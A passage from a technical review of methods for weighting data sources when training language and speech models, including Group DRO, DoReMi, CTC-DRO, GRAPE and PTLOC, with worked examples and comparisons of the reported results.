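where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the largest permitted number of passes over the source. Suppose that code makes up 5% of the available tokens and that R equals the total available. A mixture with 40% code would then repeat the code eight times. With k = 4, the share of code can be at most 20%.

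This procedure sets no maximum for the loss on any source or task, and its limit on repetition can raise the loss on a small source. If source B in the example supplied 5% of the data, its share could not exceed 0.20, which is below the share that gives the lowest average loss, and the predicted loss on B would be 3.60. The limit is still reasonable because the law does not account for repetition and would overstate the benefit of further passes over the same text.

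Adding a ceiling on each task's loss to the optimisation would be easy. Each predicted loss is a convex function of the mixture, so the problem would remain convex and the same kind of solver could handle it. Predicting the full-size model's losses is harder. The proxies rank mixtures in nearly the same order as models with a billion parameters do (a rank correlation of about 0.90), which is enough for choosing a mixture with a low average loss. But to apply a ceiling, the developer needs the actual value of the large model's loss and would have to extrapolate it, as Ye and colleagues do.

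The tasks also determine which sources matter. When Chen and colleagues divided web text into topics, they got better mixtures by leaving whole topics out of some proxies' training data. They suggest that the best mixtures exclude topics with little useful content, such as adult material. The same procedure could give almost no weight to a minority dialect if none of the 52 tasks covers it.

### Sampling share and learning rate as separate controls

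When a developer raises a source's sampling share, the model sees more text from the source, and errors on the source have more influence on each parameter update. The developer can change that influence without changing the amount of text by multiplying the source's loss by a coefficient.

Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* that a source's best sampling rate and best loss weight can differ in linear regression. In their model, all sources follow the same true relation, but some have noisier labels. The best loss weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so a source with four times the noise variance should get a quarter of the weight. Sampling should favour sources whose gradients vary most between examples. This advice would not protect a noisy source that has patterns of its own, because it relies on the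 model learning the same relation from the cleaner sources.

In October 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, applied the distinction to language models. Let uᵢ be the coefficient on the loss of source i, gᵢ its average gradient and η the learning rate. A step of plain gradient descent is then

−η Σᵢ hᵢ uᵢ gᵢ,

so the coefficient has the same effect as a separate learning rate ηuᵢ for the source. With optimisers that rescale gradients, such as AdamW, this is only approximately true.

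Li and colleagues prove a theorem about two sources, each a linear regression problem with normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels. The sources use entirely separate features, so training on one neither helps nor hurts the other, and every training step uses fresh samples. The theorem compares a run that tunes a learning rate for each source with a run that uses a single learning rate for both and samples the sources in different shares. Whatever shares the two runs use, the second has a higher expected final loss than the first on at least one source.

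The proof relies on the sources not interacting, so the final loss on each depends only on its own share and learning rate. More samples per step make a source's gradient less noisy, which lowers the best loss it can reach. Any change of shares takes samples away from at least one source, and that source then ends with a higher loss even if the common learning rate is ideal for it.

Their formulas are easy to apply to a small case in which each source has one feature, with a variance of 1 in source 1 and 3 in source 2, and each training step uses eight samples. If a source has n samples per step and its ideal learning rate, each step multiplies its expected loss by 2/(n + 2). The table gives the share of the initial loss that remains after three steps.

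| Samples per step | Learning rates | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.44 for both | 25% | 3.7% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.89 for both | 1.1% | 30% |
| 4 and 4 | 1.33 and 0.44 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

With equal shares, a common rate that is ideal for source 2 is too slow for source 1. The 7:1 split makes a single rate ideal for both, but leaves source 2 with only one sample per step. Separate rates solve the problem without taking samples from either source, although source 1 does best with seven samples.

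The model in the theorem has enough capacity for both sources, and both losses would reach zero with enough training, so separate rates only speed up training. When capacity is scarce, a source's share and coefficient affect the training objective only through their product, hᵢuᵢ. The same parameters minimise the objective however a developer divides that product between share and coefficient, so coefficients cannot remove the competition for capacity.

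### What reweighting gained in language models

The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text and worked mathematics problems. These are some of the results after 30 billion tokens with the Muon optimiser:

| Web text : mathematics | Coefficients | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1:1 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| 7:1 | 1:2 | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| 7:1 | 1:7 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
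| 3:1 | 1:1 | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| 3:1 | 1:2 | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| 1:1 | 1:1 | 31.7 | 59.9 |

With the 7:1 mixture, doubling the coefficient for mathematics improved scores on both GSM8K and MMLU without any change in the data. But the 1:1 mixture without special coefficients beat the 7:1 mixture by 32 points on GSM8K and slightly on MMLU, so the 7:1 mixture was a weak starting point for these two benchmarks.

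Coefficients are more useful when a source has too little data to fill a larger share of the mixture. Li and colleagues had 17.2 billion tokens of mathematics. Giving mathematics half of the mixture in their longest run, of 240 billion tokens, would have required repeating that data about seven times. They instead used 7 parts web text to 0.5 parts each of mathematics and code, and adjusted the coefficients. The GSM8K score rose from 29.7 to 46.8, MMLU rose from 34.1 to 35.0, and the other three benchmarks also improved.

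Finding good coefficients by trial and error would take many training runs, so that run used an automatic rule called LARE. It sets each coefficient inversely proportional to the square root of the source's current loss, then rescales the coefficients to average one. The square root comes from a simplified classification problem in which gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss.

LARE gives less weight to sources with a high loss. A source with a loss of 4.0 gets half the coefficient of one with a loss of 1.0. In these experiments, that favoured mathematics, which had the lower loss. If the model predicted a dialect badly, LARE would reduce the dialect's influence, whereas a method for protecting the dialect should increase it.

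The per-source losses also show a trade-off. In models with 124 to 774 million parameters, LARE lowered the held-out loss on mathematics by about 6% to 7% but raised the loss on web text by 0.3% to 0.5%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trade-off appeared in the benchmarks when mathematics already had a large share of the mixture. At 1:1, LARE lowered MMLU by 0.5 to 0.9 points with each of three optimisers. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so small differences in MMLU may be due to chance. The gains on GSM8K are more convincing, since they ranged from 4.9 to 12.1 points across all nine combinations of optimiser and mixture.

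### Larger models and smaller shares

It is less clear how much the best mixture changes with model size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) compares two formulas. The additive formula separates the effect of the mixture from the effects of model size and training length, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The joint formula lets these effects interact, so the best mixture can change with scale.

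Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to small models and used them to predict the losses of larger ones. For language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the joint formula was more accurate on arXiv papers (an error of 1.62% against 2.09%) but less accurate on GitHub code (2.51% against 1.17%). In models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on text and images together, the mixtures chosen with the two formulas performed about equally well, so any shift there was too small to matter much. Every source in the mixtures used for fitting had a share of at least about 0.1. The results therefore provide little evidence about a source with a share of 0.01, because a small model may be below the threshold for learning anything from it.

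The shift mattered more for Dai and Zheng. Their recalculated mixtures also gave a lower loss in a jump from 122 million parameters to a billion, which is larger than the jump described earlier. In this larger jump, the recalculated mixture did as well as one from the additive formula fitted to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running the trials close to the final size therefore also avoids much of the problem, but it takes more compute.

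### Where one source ends and another begins

All of these methods start from a list of sources, and a ceiling applies only to the average loss on each listed source. Suppose a speech corpus is listed as one source, but 80% of it is in a dialect with a loss of 2.8 and 20% is in a dialect with a loss of 3.8. The corpus has an average loss of 3.0, so it meets a ceiling of 3.0 even though the second dialect is 0.8 above it.

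A finer division would reveal this, but the search would require more computation. During the development of Olmo, Chen and colleagues repeatedly added, removed, split and revised datasets. In an experiment that imitates this process, five updates led to 64 sources, which by their own rule require at least 195 proxy models. To train fewer, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected sources fixed after each update and recalculated only the total weight of those sources and the individual weights of the affected ones. This achieved 95% of the improvement from recalculating every weight, with 74% fewer proxy runs.

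A developer could group texts by their effect on the model instead of by labels such as "Wikipedia" or "books". In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue for this because two texts with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, whatever their origin. When they plotted the gradients of texts from different sources, the sources formed separate clusters early in training and overlapped later. The plots show only a few directions out of millions, so the model may still have treated the overlapping sources differently. Their method, DoGraph, computes the gradient of every example at the start of each pass over the data, sorts the examples into clusters and chooses a weight for each cluster.

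DoGraph's gains were modest. With a GPT-2-sized model, it reached an average accuracy of 37.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for a method that weights data by its current loss and 35.4% for equal weights. Its validation perplexity was almost the same as the loss-based method's (3.09 against 3.10).

Clusters like these also make it hard to guarantee a limit on the loss for a particular group of users. DoGraph redraws the clusters in every pass, so a limit on one cluster would cover different texts each time. Speakers of a dialect need a limit on the loss for their dialect, even if its gradients resemble those of the standard language, so somebody has to label the recordings by dialect.

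## Training for the worst-served source

Choosing mixture weights before training depends on predicting how they will affect each source's loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training. It gives more weight to sources with higher losses, aiming to minimise the highest per-source loss.

### Minimising the highest loss

If θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for the loss on source g, Group DRO looks for the parameters that achieve

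min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

In the opening example, model B has the lower average loss, but model A is better by Group DRO's criterion because its highest loss is 3.00 and B's is 4.50. Unlike the average, the highest loss is also an upper limit on the loss for any mixture of the sources. The developer therefore knows that A's loss on any such mixture is at most 3.00, without knowing how much people will use the model on each source.

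The same objective can be written with weights q_g that are never negative and add up to one:

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

For fixed losses, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst source, so the two forms have the same value. The second form lets the weights change gradually. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it for an online algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first updates the weights,

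q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_j q_j exp(η L_j),

where η is a step size, and then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose sources A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, their losses are 2.00 and 3.00, and η is 1 (real step sizes are far smaller). The update multiplies A's weight by e², giving 3.69, and B's by e³, giving 10.04. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The table continues the calculation for two versions of source B, keeping A's loss at 2.00.

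| Update | Loss on B, much left to learn | Weight of B | Loss on B, irreducible loss of 2.90 | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 3.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 2.91 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.77 | 2.90 | 0.98 |

Group DRO works as intended when the model can still learn a lot about B. The extra weight lowers B's loss, and the weight falls again once B's loss is below A's.

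Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on labelled data. In one dataset, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird against a land background. A network can do well on average by judging the background instead of the bird. Group DRO often helped little when the network was large enough to fit every training example, because all the training losses were then close to zero. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% both with Group DRO and with ordinary training on the average loss. Stopping training early raised the Group DRO accuracy to 88.3%.

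Pre-training losses on fresh text never get close to zero, so this problem mainly affects small sources that the model sees many times. If the model memorises such a source, the source's training loss falls and Group DRO treats it as well served, even if its held-out loss is still high. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 1, this adds 0.10 for a group of 100 examples and 0.01 for a group of 10,000.

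### When the highest loss cannot fall

In the second version of source B, the loss starts only 0.10 above its irreducible value, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from B. B's weight still rises towards 1. The weights start to move back only when A's loss exceeds 2.90. By then A's loss has risen by 0.90, and the objective has not reflected any of that increase because B's loss was still the highest.

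Using excess losses would reverse the first update. If A's irreducible loss is 1.00, its excess loss is 1.00 and B's is 0.10, so A's weight rises to 0.71.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) had already met this problem when they applied worst-case training to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, compared with 43 for a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news. To reduce this damage, they sorted the sentences into topics automatically and trained for the worst mixture of topics. They capped each topic's weight at its share of the training data divided by a constant, so that a tiny topic could not dominate. With ordinary losses, however, training concentrated almost entirely on hard topics such as long news stories.

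They solved this by subtracting a baseline from each topic's loss. The baseline was the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. It can be higher than the irreducible loss, as long as the excess is the same for every topic. With this correction, perplexity on the reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the same mixture, which reversed half of the 11-point increase caused by adding news.

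A bigram model is a poor baseline for sources whose predictability comes from distant context. In program code, for example, a variable name often recurs many lines later. A bigram model can't use this, so its loss on code is far above the irreducible loss, and the language model beats it easily. Training would then reduce the weight on code as if it were well served.

### DoReMi and its reference model

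In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to large-scale pre-training with a method called DoReMi, which uses a full language model as the baseline. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as equal shares of every source.
2. Train another small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model. DoReMi computes the excess for each token and replaces negative values with zero before averaging.
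3. Average the weights over all of the proxy's training steps.
4. Train the large model on the resulting mixture with the ordinary averaged loss.

Only the proxy is trained to reduce the worst source's loss. The large model is trained on the resulting mixture, with no guarantee about its highest source loss. Clipping negative per-token excess losses to zero can also distort the comparison. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of a source's tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25.

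Later comparisons have been unfavourable. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, trained models with 160 million parameters on seven sources. It took DoReMi's mixture from an earlier study. The last column gives the difference in loss implied by the two perplexities.

| Source | Perplexity, equal shares | Perplexity, DoReMi mixture | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 11.46 | 12.71 | +0.10 |
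| Books | 62.53 | 80.09 | +0.25 |
| C4 | 66.43 | 82.60 | +0.22 |
| Common Crawl | 59.29 | 71.76 | +0.19 |
| GitHub | 6.71 | 5.75 | −0.15 |
| Stack Exchange | 13.98 | 14.26 | +0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 28.31 | 29.54 | +0.04 |
| All sources | 25.74 | 28.32 | +0.10 |

DoReMi's mixture was worse on six of the seven sources. It also did badly by DoReMi's own standard, which is the highest excess loss on any source. With the equal-shares model as the reference, that was 0.25, on books, compared with zero for the equal-shares model itself.

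In a second test, with only 300 million tokens, DoReMi did worse than equal shares on all seven sources. Its average perplexity was 36.91, compared with 31.53, and the gap was much wider for a billion-parameter model (56.53 against 29.91). These are small experiments by the developers of a rival method, and Xie and colleagues designed DoReMi for a very different setting from repeated training on such a small corpus. Still, DoReMi did not protect the worst source in either test.

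*TANDEM* proves that equal shares are an optimal mixture for an average that counts every source equally, if training and held-out losses are the same and training reaches its minimum. This could explain why equal shares are hard to beat on average, but not why DoReMi did worse on its worst source.

In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also report better held-out losses than DoReMi's for billion-parameter models. They chose their mixture by using small models to predict losses. They add that DoGE, which aims to lower the average loss by giving more weight to sources whose gradients help reduce it, had reached a lower average than DoReMi.

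### Unstable weights and noisy losses

One possible reason for DoReMi's poor results is that its weights don't settle. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show a run in which the weights oscillate strongly throughout training. They attribute this to noise, since the model sees each text only once and the loss on a small batch is a rough estimate. DoReMi averages the weights into a single mixture, but the proxy may never have used that mixture. For example, if a source's weight alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, a weight the proxy never used.

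Noise in the losses also has a lasting effect on Group DRO's weights. After any number of updates, the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' weights is its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between their losses. One unusually high loss therefore stays in the sum until the end of training.

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate specialist models for mathematics, code and instruction following. This training takes place after pre-training but uses the same weight update. With unadjusted losses, code eventually received the whole training budget, while instruction following received almost nothing, although it had fallen furthest from its own best level.

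Dividing each loss by its initial value only partly helped. The area with the worst loss, out of three, changed 52 times in 145 steps, and on more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the worst and the next worst was smaller than the typical noise. A burst in the code loss then raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end, even though code was no longer the worst.

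DoReMi's weights also depend on the reference model. *TANDEM* argues that a fixed reference can't reflect how training is going, but doesn't measure how much the choice of reference matters. The capacity threshold described earlier suggests that if the reference and the proxy are both too small to learn a source's facts, the source's excess loss will be close to zero, and DoReMi won't raise its weight even if the large model could learn those facts.

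### Why a speech loss grows with the length of a recording

In speech recognition, the usual loss depends on how long the recordings are, which creates an additional difficulty. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) adapts Group DRO to account for this. The paper uses the method to fine-tune self-supervised speech models on transcribed recordings, not to pre-train them.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a speech recogniser without marking when each character occurs. For each short frame of a recording, the model gives a probability for every character and for a blank. Merging repeated characters and then removing blanks turns a sequence of these symbols into a transcript, so "–aa–b", where – is a blank, becomes "ab". The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that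 sum.

A one-letter transcript shows why length matters. Suppose the correct transcript is "a" and, in every frame, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "a" and 0.5 to the blank. With D frames, each sequence of these two symbols has a probability of 0.5^D, and D(D + 1)/2 of the sequences reduce to "a".

| Frames | Sequences that give "a" | Probability of the transcript | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
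| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.054 | 2.92 |
| 20 | 210 | 0.0002 | 8.52 |

The loss is about 30 times as high with 20 frames as with two, even though the model is equally unsure in every frame. Longer recordings allow more sequences, but the probability of each one shrinks much faster than their number grows.

Bartelds and colleagues found that Group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight because many of its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best. In one language set, Spanish recordings averaged 11.1 seconds and German ones 4.8 seconds. With ordinary training, an MMS model had character error rates of 7.2% on Spanish and 5.4% on German. Group DRO raised the Spanish rate only to 8.4%, but it raised the German rate to 27.6%. The rate for English, whose recordings are also short, rose from 11.1% to 27.0%. Among the four languages with long recordings,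 the largest increase was 5.6 points, on Russian.

Simply dividing each loss by length did not help. In tests on another set, Group DRO's error on the worst language with MMS rose from 86.6% to 91.5% when the researchers divided the loss by the number of frames, and to 170.7% when they divided it by the number of characters. They explain that dividing by length also shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which contain the most information. They don't report a test that uses the divided loss only to update the group weights, which would have avoided that side effect.

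### Length-matched batches and a smoothed update

CTC-DRO instead makes the batches comparable. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of speech from one language. The algorithm adds up the losses of the recordings in a batch rather than averaging them. Suppose the loss is 4 per second of speech in two languages, one with ten-second recordings and the other with five-second ones. The mean loss per recording is 40 in the first and 20 in the second, but the sum over 50 seconds is 200 in both. The algorithm updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

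This doesn't correct for differences in transcript length or irreducible loss. The second change, a smoothed weight update, is meant to limit their effect:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g / (q_g + α)) / Σ_j q_j exp(η L_j / (q_j + α)).

Dividing by q_g + α makes the increase smaller for a language that already has a large weight. A small α makes the weights more even, while a very large one brings back ordinary Group DRO.

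For fixed losses, the weights stop changing when L_g / (q_g + α) is the same for every language. If |G| is the number of languages, this gives

q_g = L_g (1 + |G|α) / Σ_j L_j − α.

If two sources have losses of 2.00 and 3.00, the one with the higher loss ends up with a weight of 0.62 at α = 0.1, 0.70 at α = 0.5 and 0.80 at α = 1. Ordinary Group DRO would eventually give it all the weight. Smoothing limits the damage, but the source with the higher loss still gets more weight even if the model can't improve on it.

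When α is close to zero, the formula makes each weight proportional to the language's loss. If the weights reflect the current losses, training then follows the gradient of the sum of the squared losses, a compromise between minimizing the average loss and training only for the worst language.

However, smoothing weakens as languages are added. The formula gives a language zero weight when its loss falls to |G|α/(1 + |G|α) times the mean loss. At α = 0.1, this threshold is 38% of the mean for six languages and 64% for 18. At α = 1, it is 86% and 95%, so in a long training run even a language with a loss only slightly below the mean could lose most of its weight.

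### Results for fine-tuned speech models

Bartelds and colleagues drew five sets of six languages from ML-SUPERB 2.0. Each set had two languages with very low error rates in earlier tests, two with very high ones and two in between. Every language had an hour of training speech and ten minutes each for development and testing. They fine-tuned all parameters of XLS-R and MMS in three ways: ordinary training with length-matched batches, Group DRO and CTC-DRO. For the first two sets, they repeated the experiment with all the available data. The table shows the character error rates (CERs) for XLS-R.

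| Set | Worst language: ordinary | Worst language: Group DRO | Worst language: CTC-DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: Group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.8 |
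| 1, all data | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 26.9 |
| 2, all data | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 | 28.0 | 44.0 | 18.8 |

Across the 14 comparisons for the two models, CTC-DRO had the lowest error on the worst language in all 14 and the lowest average error in 13. Group DRO had a higher average error than ordinary training in all 14, and a higher error on the worst language in seven. CTC-DRO's largest improvements, 47.1% on the worst language and 32.9% on average, are both in the last row of the table. The worst language in that row is Cantonese, and its error rate with CTC-DRO is still above 50%.

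Both changes to the algorithm, length matching and smoothing, were necessary. On the fifth set, XLS-R's error on the worst language was 71.5% with both, 115.2% without length matching and 194.2% without smoothing. The method adds about 1% to the training time.

The smaller gains are less certain. With four random seeds, XLS-R improved by an average of 17.9 points on the first set, but ordinary training varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 15.0 points) that comparing single runs could be misleading. On the third set, MMS improved by 0.7 points on average and XLS-R got worse by 1.5. The researchers did not repeat the runs behind the largest improvements. They also chose among six settings of η and α by the error on the worst-performing language in the development data, and did not describe a similar selection for ordinary training. Halving the batch length reduced XLS-R's improvement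 on the fifth set from 37.7% to 15.8%.

Error rates after fine-tuning are only indirect evidence about the pre-trained representation, and CTC-DRO is applied only after pre-training. Bartelds and colleagues leave its use in pre-training to future work.

### Weighting by the rate of improvement

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, use worst-case training during pre-training, but apply it to target tasks instead of training sources. GRAPE has two sets of weights, one for the sources in the training mixture and one for the tasks that the developer wants the model to do well. It measures progress on task n by the rate of improvement,

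r_n = (loss before a step − loss after it) / loss before it.

If the loss on one task falls from 4.00 to 3.90 and the loss on another from 1.00 to 0.95, the rates of improvement are 2.5% and 5%, so the first task gains weight even though its loss fell by more in absolute terms. GRAPE then gives more weight to the sources whose gradients would help the slow tasks. In the main experiments, it updated the task and source weights every 100 steps. Fan and colleagues put the extra gradient computation at about 15% for seven sources and six tasks.

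The GRAPE paper compares models trained on text from 20 topic clusters weighted by equal shares, DoGE or GRAPE, with six reasoning tests as targets. With 125 million parameters, average accuracy was 40.9% with equal shares, 42.5% with DoGE and 44.2% with GRAPE. With 700 million, it was 48.1%, 48.7% and 49.6%. The larger GRAPE model matched the accuracy of equal shares with about 40% fewer training tokens. It did better than equal shares on all six tests, though by only 0.01 points on one, while DoGE did better than equal shares on three.

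DoGE is the fairer comparison because it also uses the target tasks to set the mixture, though it weights them all equally, whereas equal shares are set without using them.

In another experiment, the training text was in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian, and the targets were eight other languages, including Turkish, Polish and Danish. GRAPE achieved a lower loss than both equal shares and DoGE on all eight, and Fan and colleagues report that it sped up learning by at least 60%. The target languages weren't in the training mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that GRAPE protects a small language that is. GRAPE can also remove most of the weight from a source that helps none of the targets.

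Measuring the rate of improvement does not solve the problem of irreducible loss. If a task's loss is 3.00 and its irreducible loss is 2.95, it can improve by at most 1.7%. It will soon stop improving, and GRAPE will keep raising its weight as if it were neglected. Fan and colleagues observed that their larger model concentrated on a single difficult task late in training. They suggest that conflicts between tasks caused this, but a task with little left to learn could produce the same pattern.

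Chen and colleagues avoid this in their distillation experiments by measuring how far performance on each source has fallen from its own best level. A source at its irreducible loss has not fallen, so it gains no extra weight. But a source the model never learned also gains no extra weight, so the measure is better at preventing forgetting than at helping a neglected source. Their full method beat the simpler Group DRO version on five of six benchmarks. When they removed the worst-case part and kept the protection against noise, most scores fell by less than 2%, so much of the gain probably came from handling noise.

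### The cost to the average

Critics object that worst-source training sacrifices the average, and in principle it can't improve an average that ordinary training has already minimised. If the average does improve, either ordinary training had not reached the minimum or the researchers reported a different average from the one ordinary training minimises.

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by much less than it raised accuracy on the worst group. With early stopping, its average accuracy was about one to three points below that of ordinary training that also stopped early. On the bird photographs, ordinary training had a higher average at its usual settings than with early stopping, so those settings give a stricter comparison. Against them, Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from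 60.0% to 86.0%. With a strong penalty on large parameters instead of early stopping, Group DRO had an average accuracy of 96.6% and still reached 84.6% on the worst group.

GRAPE had a higher average than DoGE, even though DoGE optimizes for the average directly. This is evidence against the objection, but the gain on the larger model was only 0.8 points. DoReMi's results support the objection, because its mixture was worse on average and did not help the worst source.

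The averages that CTC-DRO improved count every language equally, so a very high error rate on one language can dominate them. They also measure character errors, whereas ordinary training minimises the CTC loss. On the fifth set, CTC-DRO lowered MMS's average error from 26.0% to 24.3% because the error on Japanese fell from 90.0% to 57.5%. The average over the other five languages rose from 13.2% to 17.6%, and the error on German doubled to 10.9%. The gains were more widely shared in the run with the largest improvement, where the average over the languages other than Cantonese also fell, from 14.2% to 12.2%.

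The trade-off is clearest in a larger test with 18 languages and all the available data. With CTC-DRO, XLS-R's average error fell from 28.2% to 25.4%, and its error on Burmese fell from 95.5% to 44.1%. But error rose on 13 of the 18 languages. Some of the largest increases were on languages with only one corpus in the training data, such as Swati (from 7.5% to 26.4%) and Guarani (from 9.4% to 21.1%). The weaker smoothing with 18 languages may have contributed. An algorithm that gives more weight to the languages with the highest losses does little for languages like these while others have much higher losses.

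## Adding a constraint for each source

Reweighting sets how much each source counts, but not how well the model must do on it. A constraint adds that requirement to training. It can cap a source's loss, or require the model to do well on the source after a little more training on it alone. Cui and colleagues use the second kind in their method, PTLOC (pre-training with local constraints).

### A loss measured after local training

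Ordinary pre-training looks for parameters θ with a low averaged loss. PTLOC looks for parameters that are a good starting point for every source. With M sources, it aims for

min_θ (1/M) Σᵢ Lᵢ(φᵢ(θ)),

where φᵢ(θ) stands for the parameters after K steps of gradient descent on source i, starting from θ. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem. The lower level fits a separate copy of the model to each source, and the upper level chooses the θ from which these copies do best on average.

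The paper defines φᵢ as the minimum of source i's loss and uses K steps to approximate it. But the method makes sense only if K is small. If each loss had a single minimum and every copy reached it, every starting point θ would be equally good.

Cui and colleagues describe the local constraints as an addition to the averaged loss, but every term in their formula is a loss after local training. The loss of the shared model itself, Lᵢ(θ), doesn't appear. The formula also has no threshold that each source must meet.

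Each iteration of the algorithm has four steps:

1. For every source, copy the shared model and draw a batch of data from that source.
2. Take K gradient steps on the copy, with a local learning rate α.
3. Compute the gradient of the source's loss at the copy's new parameters.
4. Average the gradients of all M copies, and use the result to update the shared model with a global learning rate β.

The last step contains an approximation. Moving θ also moves the copies, so the exact gradient for K = 1 is

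(1/M) Σᵢ (I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(φᵢ).

Here I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on source i curves. Working with Hessians takes a lot of computation in a large network, so PTLOC leaves out the term αHᵢ. Cui and colleagues justify this by observing that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero in a well-trained network. This is partly why they always start PTLOC from a model that has already had ordinary pre-training.

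If the curvature were zero, as the justification assumes, the local step wouldn't change the gradient, and PTLOC would be the same as ordinary training with equal weights for all sources. PTLOC can differ from that training only in directions where at least one source's loss has curvature, and the approximation is inexact in those directions. For small α, the exact gradient for source i is about ∇Lᵢ − 2αHᵢ∇Lᵢ, while PTLOC uses about ∇Lᵢ − αHᵢ∇Lᵢ, so it keeps about half of the intended correction.

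### Two sources with unequal curvature

A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let the losses be

Lᵢ(θ) = 0.5 aᵢ (θ − mᵢ)²,

with curvatures a = (1, 9), minima at m = (0, 1), equal weights and a local learning rate of 0.1. A local step multiplies the distance to a source's minimum by 1 − 0.1aᵢ. It therefore removes 90% of the distance for source 2, which has the steep loss, but only 10% for source 1.

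Each method settles at a weighted average of the two minima. Ordinary training weights them by aᵢ, PTLOC by aᵢ(1 − αaᵢ), and PTLOC with the exact gradient by aᵢ(1 − αaᵢ)².

| | Ordinary training | PTLOC | PTLOC with exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss on source 1 | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Loss on source 2 | 0.045 | 1.125 | 3.645 |
| Mean loss | 0.225 | 0.625 | 1.825 |
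| Source 1 after one local step | 0.328 | 0.101 | 0.004 |
| Source 2 after one local step | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Mean after one local step | 0.164 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

PTLOC cuts the mean loss after a local step by about two-thirds, from 0.164 to 0.056. It does so by moving the shared model towards source 1, which is slow to learn, and relying on the local step to quickly reduce the loss on source 2. Before the local step, the mean loss is almost three times as high as with ordinary training, and the loss on source 2 is 25 times as high.

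PTLOC thus protects how well the model does on a source after a little training on it, not the model's loss before that training. This suits developers who will fine-tune a separate copy for every source, but it could harm those who plan to freeze the features or serve all sources with the same parameters.

More local steps strengthen the effect. With K = 3, PTLOC's weights are 0.729 and 0.009, so θ settles at about 0.01, almost exactly at source 1's minimum. The mean loss before adaptation is then about 2.2.

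### The link to meta-learning

PTLOC closely resembles model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML also looks for a starting point from which a few gradient steps lead to good performance on each of many tasks. The first-order version of MAML leaves out the same curvature term as PTLOC. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), this omission introduces an irreducible bias. In the example, longer training would never move PTLOC from 0.5 to 0.1.

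*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) derives the same kind of weighting for linear regression. It calls a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, which here means its loss has low curvature. Ordinary training ends up closer to the minima of the easy tasks, while MAML ends up closer to those of the hard tasks.

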